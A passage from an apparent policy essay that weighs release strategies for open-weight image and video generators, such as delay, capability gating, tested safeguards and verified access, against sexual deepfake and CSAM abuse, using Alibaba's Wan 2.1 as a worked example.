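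| The duty of American platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours | Law passed in May 2025 | In force in May 2026 | 12 months |

A delay doesn't have to last for all of such a process, because a law passed in response to one generation of models also applies to the next. But a developer that says it is waiting for defences should name them. Black Forest Labs has not named any that would lead it to publish [pro].

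Programs that detect generated pictures can adapt faster. One existing detector recognised only 47.8% of a set of Janus's pictures as fake. Leng and colleagues trained another detector on 42,000 pictures, half real and half made by seven models, including Janus, and its accuracy was above 90% for every model. When they trained it on fakes from Janus alone, it was nearly perfect on Janus but poor on the others.

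Defenders need sample images from each new generator, and they can collect them during a period of hosted access, before anyone runs the model privately. These samples help platforms and investigators more than they help the victim of a sexual deepfake.

Delay can also prevent some abuse directly. If a release would lead to r abusive pictures a month, postponing it by D months prevents up to r · D of them, even if defenders do nothing in the meantime. It prevents fewer if people can use a similar open model instead, and the developer can't stop a rival from releasing one first.

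### Should safeguards decide instead?

Kamachee and colleagues want developers to base release decisions on safeguards. They blame foreseeable harm on the combination of training a lifelike video generator without effectively filtering sexual content, leaving out sufficient safeguards after training, and then publishing the weights. On this view, a developer may publish a very capable model if it has filtered sexual content effectively and added sufficient safeguards after training. Kamachee and colleagues don't ask for a ban on powerful open models because they consider them valuable and probably inevitable.

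They also argue that early mistakes have lasting effects. Researchers found CSAM in LAION-5B in December 2023, 21 months after its introduction, and people still use models trained on the original dataset.

Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks. Staged release may burden small developers and academics more than large companies. A model also needs much the same abilities to make consensual sexual images as abusive ones, so suppressing those abilities prevents lawful uses too.

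Under an Arkansas law from April 2025, the state's attorney general can sue a developer if someone used its image generator to make a deepfake and the developer had no reasonable safeguards against this. The law has no exemption for small models.

The child-protection group Thorn (2025) asks companies to release models only after training and evaluating them for child safety. Stability AI, which publishes model weights, adopts the same principle in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, so the principle is compatible with openness. In December 2025, Thorn and the UK government's AI Security Institute released a protocol that extends from training to the sites that host models.

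The IWF goes further and wants the law to require tests before release, to ensure that nobody can adapt a system to generate CSAM. It argues that letting organisations test models, as British law now does, is not the same as requiring developers to test them. In a poll the IWF published in March 2026, 78% of British adults agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before release.

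The IWF's standard addresses the threat to open models because it covers what people can turn a model into. Read literally, it would rule out almost every open image model today, since fine-tuning can undo known safeguards in minutes or hours and no developer could promise that adaptation is impossible. A workable version would require adaptation to take a minimum amount of effort and raise that minimum as methods improve. The IWF could reasonably reply that the harm is serious enough to justify keeping these models closed until then.

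Amodei also supports mandatory testing, but only for sufficiently capable models. He points to industry proposals that would exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. This exemption may make sense for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the risks he has in mind, because weaker models may lack the necessary ability, but it would work badly for sexual imagery. Stable Diffusion 1 is weak by present standards and came from a young company, so it would probably have been exempt.

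### Is safety a cover for pricing?

Some critics think companies keep models closed for profit and say the reason is safety. The public argument has mostly been about language models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that Anthropic wanted to shield its closed models from competition. Amodei rejected them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya criticised Anthropic's warnings about China, writing that keeping powerful AI away from a rival state may be right as American policy, "but it is not a safety argument".

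The same suspicion applies at least as well to image generators. FLUX's tiers look much like the ones a company would choose if it cared only about income, so their existence is no evidence that safety concerns influenced them.

A commercial motive doesn't make the policy ineffective. A filter on a paid service blocks the same pictures whether the company installed it to protect people or its reputation. Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do next. A company that withholds a model to make money may publish it once sales fall, even if it is no safer, and may loosen its filters if customers complain.

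### What each policy would have done with Wan 2.1

Alibaba published its video generator Wan 2.1 with little reported protection against sexual misuse. The table shows what the company could have done under each of seven policies and the probable result.

| Policy | What Alibaba would have done | Probable effect on abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Full openness | Published the weights, as it did | Hobbyists made pornography with it within about a day |
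| Full closure | Hosted every version | No private copies of Wan; some people use other open models |
| Capability gating | Published a small version and hosted the 14-billion-parameter one | Less convincing videos, unless the small version was good enough |
| Tested safeguards | Suppressed sexual content, tested altered copies, then published | Less casual abuse; determined users still fine-tune |
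| Gating by function | Published generation from text and hosted the animation of uploaded pictures | Harder to animate a stranger's photograph |
| Delay | Hosted Wan for six months, then published it | The same abuse, starting around August |
| Verified users | Gave the weights only to people who proved their identity | Little anonymous abuse until someone leaks the file |

Keeping Wan fully closed would have prevented the most abuse of Wan itself, but it would also have taken away the model people used for most of the ordinary open-model videos on Civitai. Some of the abuse would have happened anyway, because Tencent's HunyuanVideo was already public. But Wan's popularity on sexual forums suggests that many people found it better than HunyuanVideo, so closing it would still have made a difference.

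**Capability gating** is hard to judge because its effect depends on what the smaller version could do. Gating would have worked only if that version could not make a convincing sexual video, and only until another company published a better one. Otherwise, people would have built adapters for the smaller version just as quickly. The policy gives Alibaba no reason to test this before releasing the smaller version.

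**Tested safeguards** would have required Alibaba to check whether Wan could be fine-tuned for harmful uses before releasing it. People adapted Wan so quickly after its release that Alibaba could probably have found the problem in a few days by fine-tuning the model in a similar way on lawful material. Kamachee and colleagues note that some developers already test their models under harmful fine-tuning. Alibaba could then have suppressed the ability and repeated the test. Current methods would have slowed adaptation but not prevented it.

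**Gating by function** is more precise than limiting quality because it targets the ability that matters most for abuse of real people. But others can often restore what the developer left out, for example by training an adapter on a person's photographs or training the published model to start from a picture. Many animators also want to start from a picture, and they would have had to use Alibaba's servers.

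Publishing the same model six months later would have achieved little, but hosting the model would have let Alibaba see what people asked for. The week-long AI Forensics experiment suggests that Alibaba could have learned which safeguards to add from even a short trial.

Verified access works better for small groups because each additional recipient could leak the weights. If each had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% for 100 recipients and over 99% for 5,000. Alibaba could have trusted a few dozen research groups with Wan, but not as many people as eventually downloaded it. Stable Diffusion leaked before its planned release.

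Running a hosted trial for a few weeks, then applying suppression and testing altered copies, would probably have kept most of Wan's benefits while making abuse harder. This would have taken some time and computing power, which a company of Alibaba's size could spare.

### Which objections defeat capability gating?

One reason capability gating fails as a complete safety policy is that a model's general quality is a poor predictor of whether people can use it to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A developer could follow the policy and still publish a model without safeguards that is as weak as Stable Diffusion 1, which people have used for years to make NCII. Better control of the flagship can't prevent this because the harm comes from the published model, so the developer has to test that model too.

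"Weaker" also has no fixed meaning. A company that releases everything except its best model will release more capable models every year. If next year's second-best model can make convincing video with sound from a single photograph, the policy permits its release because a better one exists. A developer needs a limit based on what a model can do, regardless of where it ranks in the product range.

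Other objections only call for added conditions:

| Objection | Condition that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Companies can run hosted models carelessly | Maintain filters and publish violation figures |
| The company may be protecting its sales | State the danger that justifies withholding each model |
| Similar open models already exist | Compare altered copies of the new model with altered copies of its rivals |
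| Users can fine-tune the safeguards away | Measure how much effort that takes before release |
| Withholding keeps customers dependent on a few suppliers | Set a date for reviewing the decision |

Fine-tuning is a problem for any policy that publishes weights, so it is not a particular reason to reject releasing only weaker models. Only withholding all weights avoids the problem, and that works only for models nobody has released yet.

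Capability gating can also reveal dangers that testing misses. Testers look for the dangers they can think of, but some, like fine-tuning with DreamBooth, appear only after release. If a model has an important new ability, hosting it for several months lets the developer see unexpected uses while it can still respond to them.

Withholding a stronger model is therefore defensible as a temporary measure if the model has new abilities and the developer also tests and adds safeguards to the weaker models it releases. The safety case for withholding an image generator is much weaker when its main improvements are sharper lettering and better lighting. A company may still offer that model only through its own service to make money, but it should say that this is the reason.
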